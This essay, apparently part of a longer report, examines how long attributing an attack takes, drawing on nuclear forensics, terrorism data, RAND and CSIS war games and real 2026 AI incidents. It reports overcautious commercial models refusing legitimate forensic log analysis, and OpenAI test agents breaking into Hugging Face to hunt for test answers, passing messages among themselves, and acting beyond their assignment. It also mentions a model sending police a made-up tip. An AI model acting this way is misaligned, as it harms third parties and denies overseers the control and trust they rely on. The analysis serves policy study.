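China announced its first test on the day it took place, 16 October 1964, so again nobody had to find the culprit. Within about a week, American analysts knew from the debris that the fuel was uranium-235. Most of them had expected plutonium and had not thought that China would have enough enriched uranium so soon. The laboratories' finding corrected a belief that intelligence officers had held for some time. In a crisis, the same kind of result could clear a suspect that everyone had assumed was guilty.

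### How long the answers take

In 2008 the American Physical Society and AAAS estimated when each kind of finding would be ready. The right-hand column adds what each finding would mean for the accusation.

| Finding | When it would be ready | Bearing on who was responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The explosion was nuclear | An hour or less | None |
| Yield | Hours | Little, unless the bomb was very large |
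| Uranium or plutonium | Hours to days | Rules out some makers |
| Isotopes of the fuel | Several days after samples reach a laboratory | Rules out more makers |
| Age and production history | A week to months | May suggest a country or plant |
| Design of the weapon | Weeks to months | May separate a state's warhead from a crude device |

The working group warned that delays in reaching the site or moving samples could make these times longer, and that scientists would have to revise some early results.

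Two later reviews discuss the timeline without publishing a figure. In 2010 the National Research Council committee called it "longer than is desired" and thought research could shorten it markedly. By 2021 the National Academies committee found that it had improved, largely because the Air Force centre that runs the analysis had looked for tasks its laboratories could do at the same time. The 2021 committee put the specifics in a restricted version of its study.

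The most pessimistic estimate that gives a timeline comes from *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics?* (2015), an article for the Federation of American Scientists by Philip Baxter, then a doctoral student in international affairs. Baxter estimated that useful results would take 21 to 90 days after the explosion, and he considered even that optimistic. He based the range on the 2008 estimates and on international guidance for analysing smuggled material, because the procedures for an actual explosion are secret. Smuggled material is intact and therefore easier to study than vaporised material, so using that guidance probably makes his range too short. He also cited a national laboratory scientist who said that most of the necessary processes would take at least a month.

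These estimates disagree less than they seem to. Baxter's was for when laboratories could give a nearly definite origin, a stage that takes from a week to several months in the 2008 table. He accepted that they could exclude some suspects earlier. The Chinese test shows that identifying the fuel within a week was possible sixty years ago. Reasonable planning figures would be a few days for the fuel, one or two weeks for its isotopes, and three weeks to three months for a probable maker, if somebody has a matching sample. American laboratories may now be faster at the last stage, but no public evidence shows by how much.

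The American estimates are also optimistic because the exercises behind them were easier than a real investigation would be. In those the 2010 committee reviewed, laboratories knew in advance that samples were coming and received fairly good data. A 2019 exercise called Pathfinder was supposed to test the whole process, including the sharing of secret information between agencies, but its organisers had to cut it back. Several officials assured the 2021 committee that in a real emergency "the walls would come down" between agencies with different secrecy rules. The committee thought it a mistake to count on this without practising it.

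Staffing may be the tightest constraint. In 2008 only about 35 to 50 scientists worked on nuclear forensics at the U.S. national laboratories, and the working group estimated that an emergency would need two to three times as many. Some of them would also have to help search for a second bomb. The government paid for graduate fellowships to bring in new specialists, then stopped recruiting in 2015 because it thought it had trained enough. Two departments cut their spending in 2017 and 2018 as attention moved from terrorism to rivalry with Russia and China.

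The 2021 committee regretted the cuts. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 gave much of the leadership to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's warheads. The shift in priorities was odd in one respect, because a mistaken accusation would do the most damage during a crisis with Russia or China.

The 2021 committee described an unresolved argument about what to tell leaders in the meantime. Leaders will make some decisions early and should have the best information available, even if it is incomplete. But police and intelligence agencies insist on following their procedures under pressure, because the procedures exist to prevent mistakes. A preliminary finding could be dangerous in a crisis. For example, plutonium fuel could point to the rival or to several other states, but an official who already suspects the rival may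 take it as confirmation.

### From the weapon to the order

Debris cannot show who ordered a strike, because a stolen warhead leaves the same traces as one fired on orders. If a third state attacks with its own warhead, good forensics may expose that state and will probably clear the victim's rival. If it uses one of the rival's warheads, better forensics strengthens the case against the rival.

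In the American system, laboratories send their results to an Attribution Assessment Group, which combines them with police and intelligence reports before anyone advises the president. The National Academies committee noted that intelligence and police work might be at least as important as forensics. That evidence would have to come from custody records, intercepted messages, informants and the accused state itself, and each of these sources has weaknesses.

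Custody records show which warheads a country has and where each one should be. A missing warhead would support a claim of theft, but the accused country keeps the records and could alter them. The records can also be wrong. In August 2007 an American bomber carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake, and nobody realised for about a day and a half that the warheads were missing from their bunker. No treaty has ever given one nuclear power the right to count another's stored warheads, so an inspection would need special permission during a crisis.

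Intercepted messages can provide direct evidence of an order, but only if someone was already monitoring the right channel and could read the messages. Governments are also reluctant to publish them because doing so can expose the source. In April 1986 President Reagan justified bombing Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and its mission in East Berlin about a nightclub bombing ten days earlier. This helped his case but also revealed to the Libyans that the Americans could read their communications. A government that keeps such messages secret protects its source, but it asks its allies to take the accusation on trust.

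An informant close to the rival's leaders might know whether they gave the order. Few governments have such an informant, and contacting one safely could take days or weeks while the other side is hunting for spies. Informants may also lie for their own reasons. The American government's case for invading Iraq in 2003 relied partly on a defector, code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. A catalyst trying to frame the rival could also supply a false informant.

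Help from the accused state would be the most valuable. Its scientists could collect fallout and compare it with records of their own nuclear material faster than anyone else, and they might discover before the victim did that the bomb was theirs. The government would then have to decide whether to admit that it had lost control of a warhead. Admitting this would make its denial of responsibility more believable, but it would also confirm that the bomb was its own. Opening its bases and command records would reveal secrets that the victim could use in a war.

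This kind of cooperation has cleared a suspect before. In 2003 international inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuges, the machines that separate uranium isotopes. Iran said that the parts had arrived from abroad already contaminated. In 2005 Pakistan sent similar parts to the inspectors, and the isotopes on them largely supported Iran's explanation. The inspectors could check Iran's account only because a third country agreed to provide samples, and the process took about two years.

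The victim would also have to convince others. The American Physical Society and AAAS warned that political pressure for a quick answer could lead to "mistaken or opportunistic identification of the originating source". They recommended a standing panel of independent experts to tell leaders what was known, how confidently, and where agencies disagreed. Foreign reviewers might make the finding more credible, but they would need access to secret information. Because fallout spreads, laboratories in other countries would do their own analyses anyway, and neutral scientists might contradict a government with a weak case.

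### The record of past terrorist attacks

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press thought this emphasis on the limits of forensics was misplaced. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they asked whether a state could use terrorists to deliver a bomb and remain anonymous. They concluded that it almost certainly could not, based on how often investigators had identified the attackers in a decade of ordinary terrorism.

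Investigators identified the attackers in only 40 to 45% of all attacks in the Global Terrorism Database, a large catalogue of attacks, according to Leah (2013) in *Article Review 25*. The rate rose with the number of deaths. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that it was 40% for attacks that killed up to four people and 73% for those with very high casualties. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally, it was 97%.

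Lieber and Press inferred that governments work harder to solve an attack when more people die, and that the effort after a nuclear explosion would be unprecedented. They argued that once investigators had identified the terrorist group responsible, its sponsor would be easy to find, because few states support terrorists, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one. In their view, a state would also give a bomb only to a group it had worked with for years, and that relationship would already be known.

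*States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, credits these successes to intercepted calls, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies. It acknowledges gaps in forensics but criticizes officials who dwell on them for encouraging enemies to think that an anonymous attack is possible.

This is good evidence that secrecy is hard to keep, and it suggests that a group that bombed an American or allied city would probably be identified eventually. It is weaker evidence about a catalytic war.

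Many terrorists want credit, and a group that claims an attack saves investigators most of the work. Each claim therefore raises the attribution rate. The American Physical Society and AAAS expected that even a group behind a nuclear attack might identify itself. A catalyst would hide its role, so the attribution rate for attackers who tried to blame someone else would be more useful.

The rates also measure how often somebody identified an attacker, not how often the first accusation was right. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA that day and continued to do so while the police gathered evidence against Islamist militants. The police arrested the first suspects two days after the attack. A tally of solved cases would count Madrid as a success, but if the government had been deciding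 whether to fire nuclear missiles at ETA's supposed sponsor, it would have needed the right answer within those two days.

Lieber and Press's argument assumes that the nuclear material came from a state, but it might come from an individual like A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology abroad. If a bomb of Pakistani origin exploded in India, their reasoning would lead to the Pakistani government, whether or not it had known about the attack. A shorter list of possible state sponsors also makes it easier for a catalyst to guess whom the victim will blame.

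Their data also cover terrorist groups that intelligence services were already watching. A state that acted through its own agents would leave different evidence. An AI system acting without orders would have no members to arrest and no history of earlier attacks, but it would leave records on the computers it had used.

### When governments strike back

Baxter raised a different objection, that a correct attribution could still come too late. Lieber and Press had looked at whether investigators solved each case, while he looked at how long governments waited before they retaliated. He took terrorist attacks between 1990 and 2004 that had killed at least 50 people or injured more than 100, left out those that governments answered on the same day, and matched the remaining 263 to a database of news events.

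Governments took an average of 22 days to respond to the attacks with force or arrests, and the median was 12 days. They responded to about 80% of the attacks within 30 days, and the longest delay was 164 days. By one estimate, forensics needs at least 21 days to produce a useful result, so more than half of these governments would have acted before they had one.

Baxter also compared conventional attacks with chemical, biological and radiological ones, which he called "unconventional". Governments responded to the unconventional attacks slightly faster, after a median of 10 days. They knew who was responsible in only 20 of the 54 unconventional cases (37%), compared with 177 of the 209 conventional ones (85%). Governments retaliated after all 54 unconventional attacks. He concluded that governments retaliate after a frightening attack whether or not they know who did it.

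That conclusion is too strong for the data. Fifty-four mass-casualty attacks with chemical, biological or radiological weapons is a surprisingly high number for those years, and the category may include attacks with other or unknown weapons. Baxter also said he counted only actions against the group responsible, which is hard to reconcile with 34 cases in which the group was unknown. And he treated arrests and missile strikes as the same kind of response, but arresting suspects within 12 days does not show that a government would launch nuclear weapons that quickly.

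Governments have also waited much longer than this. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Early suspicion fell on Iran and a Palestinian group. American and British investigators charged two Libyans almost three years later, and neither government took military action over the bombing in the meantime. Retaliating against a nuclear power would be far more dangerous than bombing a state like Libya, which is a reason to expect more patience. But a nuclear strike that destroyed a military base would also create far more pressure to act.

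In the earlier example of a victim deciding whether to wait a day, a certain answer was worth 0.62. If that answer takes 30 days, waiting is worthwhile only if the victim loses less than about 0.02 for each day of delay, a tenth of the limit when an answer might come the next day. The laboratories could not give a certain answer, so waiting for them would be worth even less.

Early exclusions and early intelligence therefore matter more to the decision than a complete forensic account. If isotope analysis in the second week ruled out the rival's arsenal as the source of the fuel, that result could stop a mistaken strike, provided leaders had not already ordered one. Baxter wanted policymakers to know in advance how slow forensic analysis is. The American Physical Society and AAAS made a similar recommendation in 2008, and proposed exercises in which senior officials would manage a nuclear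 crisis while evidence was still coming in.

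## How officials responded to attacks of unknown origin in exercises

Two American research organisations have run exercises like the ones the physicists proposed, but with cyberattacks instead of a nuclear attack. In both sets, participants played the president's senior advisers and had to recommend a response, usually before they could be sure who had attacked.

### The Robot Insurgency exercises

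The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, runs a series of exercises about sudden crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency. RAND held them over two months beginning in spring 2025 and published the results in October.

Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. The players played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. An expert briefed them on the crisis, they debated what to do, and notetakers recorded the discussion.

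Of the 50 participants across all runs, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs. In the third, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth had government experience.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. It has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States, and an intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. The players receive no information about who did it.

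The second turn is set a week later, when the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate with the players, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups spent part of the first turn debating who was responsible and whether China was involved. They said a Chinese attack would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response, including moves to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, Washington would need China's help quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

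The players thought the first and last of these responses were incompatible. A government can't easily rush forces towards Taiwan to forestall China while asking China to cooperate closely against an AI. This makes an early mistake hard to undo. If a group had guessed in the first turn that China was responsible, and persuaded the president to mobilise, it would have learned a week later that its country needed help from a government that was now preparing to fight it.

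At the end, the facilitator asked players to reconsider their first-turn advice. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players had suspected China or whether any group recommended military action against it, so the exercises show how the players reasoned but not how often a group would have attacked the wrong country.

Players in every run also worried that more attacks were coming. They said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive.

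The players wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI system quickly, trace its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They doubted the government could do this alone. Most of the experts work for private AI companies, and the owners of the affected networks would hold much of the evidence.

### Measures that suit any culprit

The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the computer defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, including commanders' communication networks. They also wanted to isolate data centres the attacker might have compromised and to plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

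Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has already taken every no-regret measure and is deciding whether to go further. It thinks that either China or a rogue AI was responsible. Compared with stopping at those measures, mobilising against China is 10 points better if China is guilty and 30 points worse if it is innocent. Cooperating closely with China is 10 points better if an AI is responsible and 20 points worse if China is. Mobilising then makes sense only above 75% confidence that China is guilty, and cooperating only below about 33%. Between those levels, the government does best to stop at the no-regret measures and keep investigating.

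Players in every run doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a large scale, and they did not know which systems were most at risk. They also expected even "no-regret" emergency measures to harm the economy and society, and wanted better estimates of that harm.

Some measures would make a country safer no matter who had attacked it, but may look threatening abroad. For example, a government that responded to a nuclear explosion by moving its leaders to bunkers and sending its submarines to sea might set off Kahn's chain of precautions. Rescuing survivors, collecting debris and searching for a second bomb would carry much less of this risk.

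The players wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, but they also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for dealing with a rogue AI. A show of force would make the channel harder to use, though having it already in place would at least let Washington explain what its forces were doing.

Some experts have since proposed something similar. In September 2026 Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai suggested a dedicated US-China military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. In the same set of proposals, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Otherwise, a country under attack might struggle to tell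 whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

### Three cyberattacks with a state behind them

In September 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research centre in Washington, published the results of three war games in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025). Current and former officials, business people and researchers played the members of a Principals Committee. In each game, a hostile state attacked American infrastructure while pursuing a conflict abroad. At the end, CSIS asked the players whether the United States was at war.

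| Suspect | Attack and deaths | What players knew about the attacker | Conflict abroad | At war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackouts, a few indirect deaths | Private firms disagreed, and intelligence agencies had not reached a view | Renewed offensive in Ukraine | 6 yes, 4 no |
| China | Poisoned water in Chicago, tens of deaths | Low confidence that the attackers were based in China | Blockade of Taiwan | 9 yes, 2 no |
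| Iran | Breached Hoover Dam, thousands of deaths | High confidence that Iran was responsible | Renewed regional fighting | 8 yes, 1 no |

In the Russia game, one security firm was highly confident that the Russian government had caused the blackouts, while another blamed activist hackers, possibly in Romania. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was still investigating. The attackers had worked through computer systems in the United States, which complicated the agency's legal authority to pursue them.

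The players disagreed about how long to wait. One wanted to blame Russia publicly at once and said "we should be willing to jump the gun". Others did not see how they could ask allies to support a forceful response without firmer evidence, but they also feared that a long delay would encourage Moscow to do more. The military options they discussed were fairly small, such as targeting Russian mercenaries in Africa or sending more troops to Poland, and some players objected even to moving forces into the region.

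Players in the China game had slightly better evidence, but it was still weak. One player warned against overreacting before they knew what they were dealing with. But China's actions around Taiwan seemed to ease such doubts, and the discussion soon focused on Taiwan, which appears 50 times in the transcript, while Chicago appears only 11 times. One player wanted to retaliate for the American deaths with a cyberattack that would kill Chinese citizens. Others worried that Beijing would respond to any attack on its own territory with direct military action.

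Players in the Iran game immediately favoured military strikes. Their written proposals included attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities and cyber forces and, in one case, regime change.

Harding and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the attacker led to slower and more tentative responses. However, six of the ten players in the Russia game voted that the country was at war with Russia, although its intelligence agencies had not said Russia was responsible. Doubt seems to have restrained what these players would do more than what they believed, so they might have supported retaliation with little further evidence.

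Most players in all three games also said that the attacker's intent did not matter. One in the China game argued that anyone who puts lye in drinking water knows that people will die. The researchers were asking whether the attacker had meant to kill, so these answers do not show that the players would have ignored proof that no government had ordered the attack. They do suggest that, after a deadly attack, officials may be slow to ask whether a government ordered it. The RAND players, whose suspects included an AI, did want to know whether the attack was an accident.

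### Which doubts held players back

The CSIS games don't establish that doubt prevents wars, because they changed too many things at once. The Iran game combined the best evidence with the most deaths and the weakest enemy. The players expected to win a fight with Iran, but repeatedly said they wanted to avoid a world war with Russia or China. Any of these differences could explain why they held back in the other two games but not against Iran. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and want to run another 30 to 40 games to separate the causes.

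The difference between the Russia and China votes could also be chance. Six of the 21 players in those two games said the country was not at war, and four of the six were in the Russia game. If the same 21 players, with their votes unchanged, had been randomly assigned to the two games, at least four of the six would have been in the Russia game about 27% of the time.

Some of the restraint also came from a lack of options. Players acting as intelligence and cyber chiefs told the others that a cyberattack on Russian infrastructure would take weeks to prepare, because such weapons are not usually kept ready. This delay would not apply to nuclear retaliation, because a president facing an unexplained nuclear explosion would have plans and missiles available within minutes.

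The CSIS players became more cautious when they did not know whom to punish, while the RAND players said that not knowing whether another attack was coming would make them more aggressive. After a nuclear explosion of unknown origin, a government would face both problems, and the uncertainty about further attacks would be much worse than in either exercise.

The designs also differed in how strongly they pointed to one suspect. In the CSIS games, a Russian offensive or a Chinese blockade gave players a motive and a culprit before any technical evidence arrived. The RAND players had no such conflict, and they argued over whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was responsible. A third party trying to provoke a war would prefer the CSIS setting. In the China game, low-confidence evidence and a crisis over Taiwan were enough for nine of the eleven players.

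In the CSIS games, the suspects were guilty because the scenario has Russian military intelligence launch the malware that causes the blackouts. The player who wanted to act early was therefore right about who was responsible. In the RAND exercises, the leading suspect was innocent. A group that had played only one of these scenarios might learn to trust its first suspicion, or to distrust it, depending on which one it played.

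Uncertainty about who is responsible can also help an attacker. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven Societal Warfare games on another scenario, in which China exploits American anger about AI through disinformation and then physical attacks on AI facilities. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report found that players struggled to attribute the campaign and agree on a response in time for it to be useful. They could not easily separate genuine protest from foreign influence. Their caution helped China even though it was responsible for the attacks, whereas in the Robot Insurgency scenario caution would have protected China from blame for something it had not done.

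### What surveys add

A survey can test the effect of certainty more directly than a war game can, because it can change one detail and leave the rest alone. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, gave 2,025 Americans pairs of invented cyberattacks and asked which response they preferred. For example, intelligence might indicate with 70% certainty that China was responsible for one attack, and with 40% certainty that Britain was responsible for the other. The form of retaliation and the risk of escalation also varied.

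Support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) reports the researchers' estimate that the public would support a response at about 60% certainty. Under the threshold rule for retaliation, this implies that people thought retaliating against an innocent country was one and a half times as bad as retaliating against a guilty one was good. That ratio is low for a decision about killing people, but the survey covered economic and diplomatic responses as well as military ones.

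How certain respondents had to be before they favored retaliation depended on which country was suspected. At 50% certainty, they leaned more towards retaliating against China than against Britain. Whether a country was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

Respondents may have set a lower threshold for rivals because they thought hitting a rival by mistake was less bad than hitting an ally by mistake, which would be consistent. Or they may have added their own suspicion of China to the stated 50%. Intelligence analysts would normally have considered China's hostility before giving a figure, so this would count the same evidence twice. Either way, a catalyst could frame a rival with weaker evidence than it would need to frame an ally.

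An earlier experiment, *Responding to uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023), varied the type and scale of an attack and the certainty and timing of its attribution. It found high support for retaliation whatever the scale, and the attack's covertness mattered most. This is a reason for caution about the CSIS games, where the death toll looked like one of the main causes of the Iran group's anger. But reading about an attack in a questionnaire may not be comparable to facing one on the scale of a burst dam with the public watching.

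People may also guess at a culprit when none is named. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy. Their experiment varied how easily a state could deny an attack, not how certain the attribution was, but they told 245 of the cadets that insurgents had crossed into Somalia and attacked American soldiers, and named no sponsor. About 58% thought a state was behind it, despite having very little evidence, but without a crisis to guide them they did not agree on which one. Iran was the most common guess, with 44 cadets, followed by China with 29 and Russia with 20.

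*Wargames as Data* (2023) notes that surveys are short, give respondents no opponent who reacts, and tend to capture people's ideals more than their behaviour. The public also does not decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so a 60% threshold among voters would matter mainly by putting pressure on a president whose advisers wanted to wait for 90%.

### What exercises cannot show

The exercises involved few people and only a handful of scenarios. Thirty people voted in the CSIS games. In the RAND exercises, a finding that all four groups did something is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if half of all possible groups would act that way, all four would do so about 6% of the time. Players in the same room also influence one another, so fifty players are not fifty independent pieces of evidence.

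The players also had no family at risk in Los Angeles and faced no real consequences for bad advice. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because people may be more willing to propose bombing in a game, or they may be more patient than officials who are frightened, tired and grieving. Some groups included experienced officials who would know what a real crisis meeting is like, but they could not reproduce its pressure in two hours.

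All the players represented the American government, so no Chinese or Russian team could misread a precaution, issue a denial or strike back. The exercises therefore provide some evidence about blame and retaliation, the third and fourth steps of a catalytic war, but none about the counter-strike.

Exercises that use cyberattacks are a poor guide to how officials would respond to a nuclear explosion. The CSIS researchers assumed that policymakers would treat a bomb that killed a dozen people in Chicago as a clear act of war, but their players argued over whether deaths from a cyberattack counted the same way. A nuclear strike would settle that question. It would also give the victim reason to fear losing its own nuclear forces, and none of these exercises put players under pressure to fire their weapons before they were destroyed.

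The RAND design is also limited as a test of whether officials would think of a hidden AI. The players knew the exercise was about advanced AI, and the first turn invited them to consider shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. They therefore had reason to suspect an AI from the start, which real officials might not have. The CSIS scenarios gave players state attackers, activists and rumours of domestic extremists to consider, but no reason to suspect an AI.

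In the RAND game, players learned after a week who had carried out the attack, and they could rely on that answer. A real government would get a disputed finding with a confidence level attached, perhaps after it had already retaliated. Smith and colleagues suggest future runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly, which would show how much good evidence helps. Runs in which players get no answer, or a confident answer that turns out to be wrong, would be at least as useful. Real AI incidents can help show whether a week is a realistic time to identify an AI attacker.

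## How long it took to learn whose AI had acted

In the RAND exercises, the players learned after a week that the attack had been carried out by AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out a series of actions by themselves. In July 2026, a similar question arose at a real company and took about as long to answer. AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Within days the company knew that software had done it, but not whose. OpenAI, the American company running the agents, did not know either.

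### The Hugging Face intrusion

The dates below come from a technical report that OpenAI published after its investigation, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and the timeline in Forlini's (2026) Fortune article, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents in a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. | |
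| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down. Tests resume on 7 July. | |
| 9 July | Agents begin the attack, and nobody notices. | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents are inside the company's systems. |
| 16 July | | The company announces that an autonomous AI agent system broke in, and that it does not know which model powered it. |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data. | |
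| 19 July | After a third alert, staff begin stopping the tests. | |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. | Staff recognise two of them as credentials the attacker had taken. |
| 21 July | The company announces that its models were responsible. | |

The published accounts give three different starting dates. Some of OpenAI's agents had reached the public internet in May, but OpenAI dates the events behind this intrusion from 8 July, when agents got online again. It dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems from 11 July. Forlini starts the attack on 9 July, using a longer account that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The dates are compatible, because by 9 July the agents had set up a base on a third party's account, which they used for the break-in two days later.

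The accounts also differ by a day on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which the software developer Simon Willison based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, lists the contact under 16 July. OpenAI's later, more detailed written report puts it on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, and that date is probably right.

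Counting from 9 July, OpenAI took 11 days to connect its agents with the intrusion. By then the agents had been stopped for seven days, and Hugging Face had gone public four days earlier. Unnamed people familiar with the investigation gave a similar account in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, saying that OpenAI did not notice until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted.

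OpenAI could easily have taken longer. The third alert, on 19 July, was about agents in later tests interfering with OpenAI's own systems, and staff came across the Hugging Face credentials only while investigating that. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, there would have been no third alert.

The identification could also have been quicker. On 27 June, on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the second alert, the people in charge of incident response did not realize that the agents had been leaving one another messages and sharing what they found. OpenAI has since accepted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

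OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Had a reporter asked that day whether OpenAI was behind the attack, the company would probably have denied it in good faith. An investigator trained to spot liars would have found nothing wrong. Even when lying would be punished, a denial is much weaker evidence if the accused has not yet found out what its own software did.

### What Hugging Face could see for itself

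Hugging Face used AI to read its log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Its staff first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work because their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on its own computers. Hugging Face said the work took hours instead of the usual days, and advised others to have a suitable model ready before an attack.

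The staff could reconstruct from the log when the intruder had acted and which credentials it had accessed. They concluded that an automated system had run the whole campaign, probably one built on a tool for security research. They could not identify the model, but wrote that it might be a hosted model whose user had bypassed its safeguards, or an unrestricted one that the attacker had downloaded.

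Neither of Hugging Face's two possibilities was right. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI itself had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Both possibilities suggest that an outsider had got hold of a model and pointed it at a target. Hugging Face's team was skilled and already knew that an AI had done it, but did not list the possibility that a developer's own test had gone wrong. The omission did no harm, because the team accused nobody.

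The log also contained some evidence of the agent's purpose. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's longer account, said that whenever the agent used a cloud command that could destroy something, it ran the command as a simulation. He concluded that it was not trying to break things. That counts against sabotage but doesn't rule out espionage, since a careful spy would also avoid damage.

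Investigators needed OpenAI's records to learn why the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The records showed that the agents were looking for the answers to the cybersecurity test and that their assignment did not include the break-in. OpenAI could also read the agents' recorded reasoning and the messages they had left for one another.

Hugging Face had one good lead of its own, the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, which it reported to OpenAI on 20 July. OpenAI's report does not give the date when Hugging Face's staff first noticed the name or explain how they interpreted it. The name alone was ambiguous, since it would appear whether OpenAI's agents had sent the traffic or a hacker had taken over the server. Bomb debris that matches a rival's arsenal is ambiguous in the same way.

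The two companies learned whose AI had acted by comparing evidence. OpenAI held credentials that its agents had collected, and Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had taken them. Both investigations had also found an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Neither company could have found this match alone. Most of the delay came from not knowing whom to ask, and the match took less than a day once the companies were discussing the right subject.

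Before the source was known, suspicion could have fallen on almost anyone. Hugging Face named no state, group or company on 16 July, though it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, so we can't tell whether investigators privately suspected a foreign government. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had been Chinese and had come from a Chinese company. He thought the result would have been "an international crisis". That is a guess about how governments would behave, but a reasonable one. Even if the intrusion had been identical, the American authorities would have had no easy way to check a Chinese company's claim that it was an accident.

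### Slower cases

Another case involving OpenAI took much longer. AI agents reached systems without permission, including the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, which is run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. His firm sells protection against such incidents, so he has a reason to stress the delays.

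The 84 days include both the time OpenAI took to notice the breach and the time it then took to tell the Australians. In the Hugging Face case the second delay was less than a day, because the victim had already announced the attack and OpenAI needed its help with the credentials. Better monitoring would shorten only the first delay. A company that has found an embarrassing breach may want to finish its investigation or consult its lawyers before it contacts a foreign government.

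If Australian officials learned of the breach only from OpenAI, they never had an unexplained attack to blame on anybody. That may be usual for quiet intrusions, since a breach can't start a dispute while it goes unnoticed. When a breach is obvious, investigators start work at once.

The same article reports two more delays. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. On 18 July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip, which went undetected for 72 days. The tip is the closest of these cases to the digital deception that Johnson worries about, because it gave officials false information. It also took far longer to come to light than the Hugging Face intrusion, which had a victim looking for the culprit.

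These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. For a rough comparison, half the governments in Baxter's study had responded to a terrorist attack within 12 days. OpenAI made its link with Hugging Face on the eleventh day after the attack began. The other three delays were at least 72 days, by which time most governments in Baxter's study had responded.

The known cases, even the slow ones, may make discovery look quicker than it is, because they exclude incidents that never came to light. If half of all such incidents surfaced within three months and the other half never did, anyone studying the known cases would find that all of them surfaced within three months. The Mitiga co-founder writes that four laboratories disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. By his own count, the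 total is probably over 80.

### Attacks that investigators blamed on people

In other cases investigators have found that an AI carried out an attack for somebody. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic runs the model on its own computers, so it could see which accounts the group had used and what the users had asked for. Few other sources show as clearly that a person gave the orders. But Anthropic published little of the evidence connecting those users to the Chinese government, so outsiders largely had to trust its judgement.

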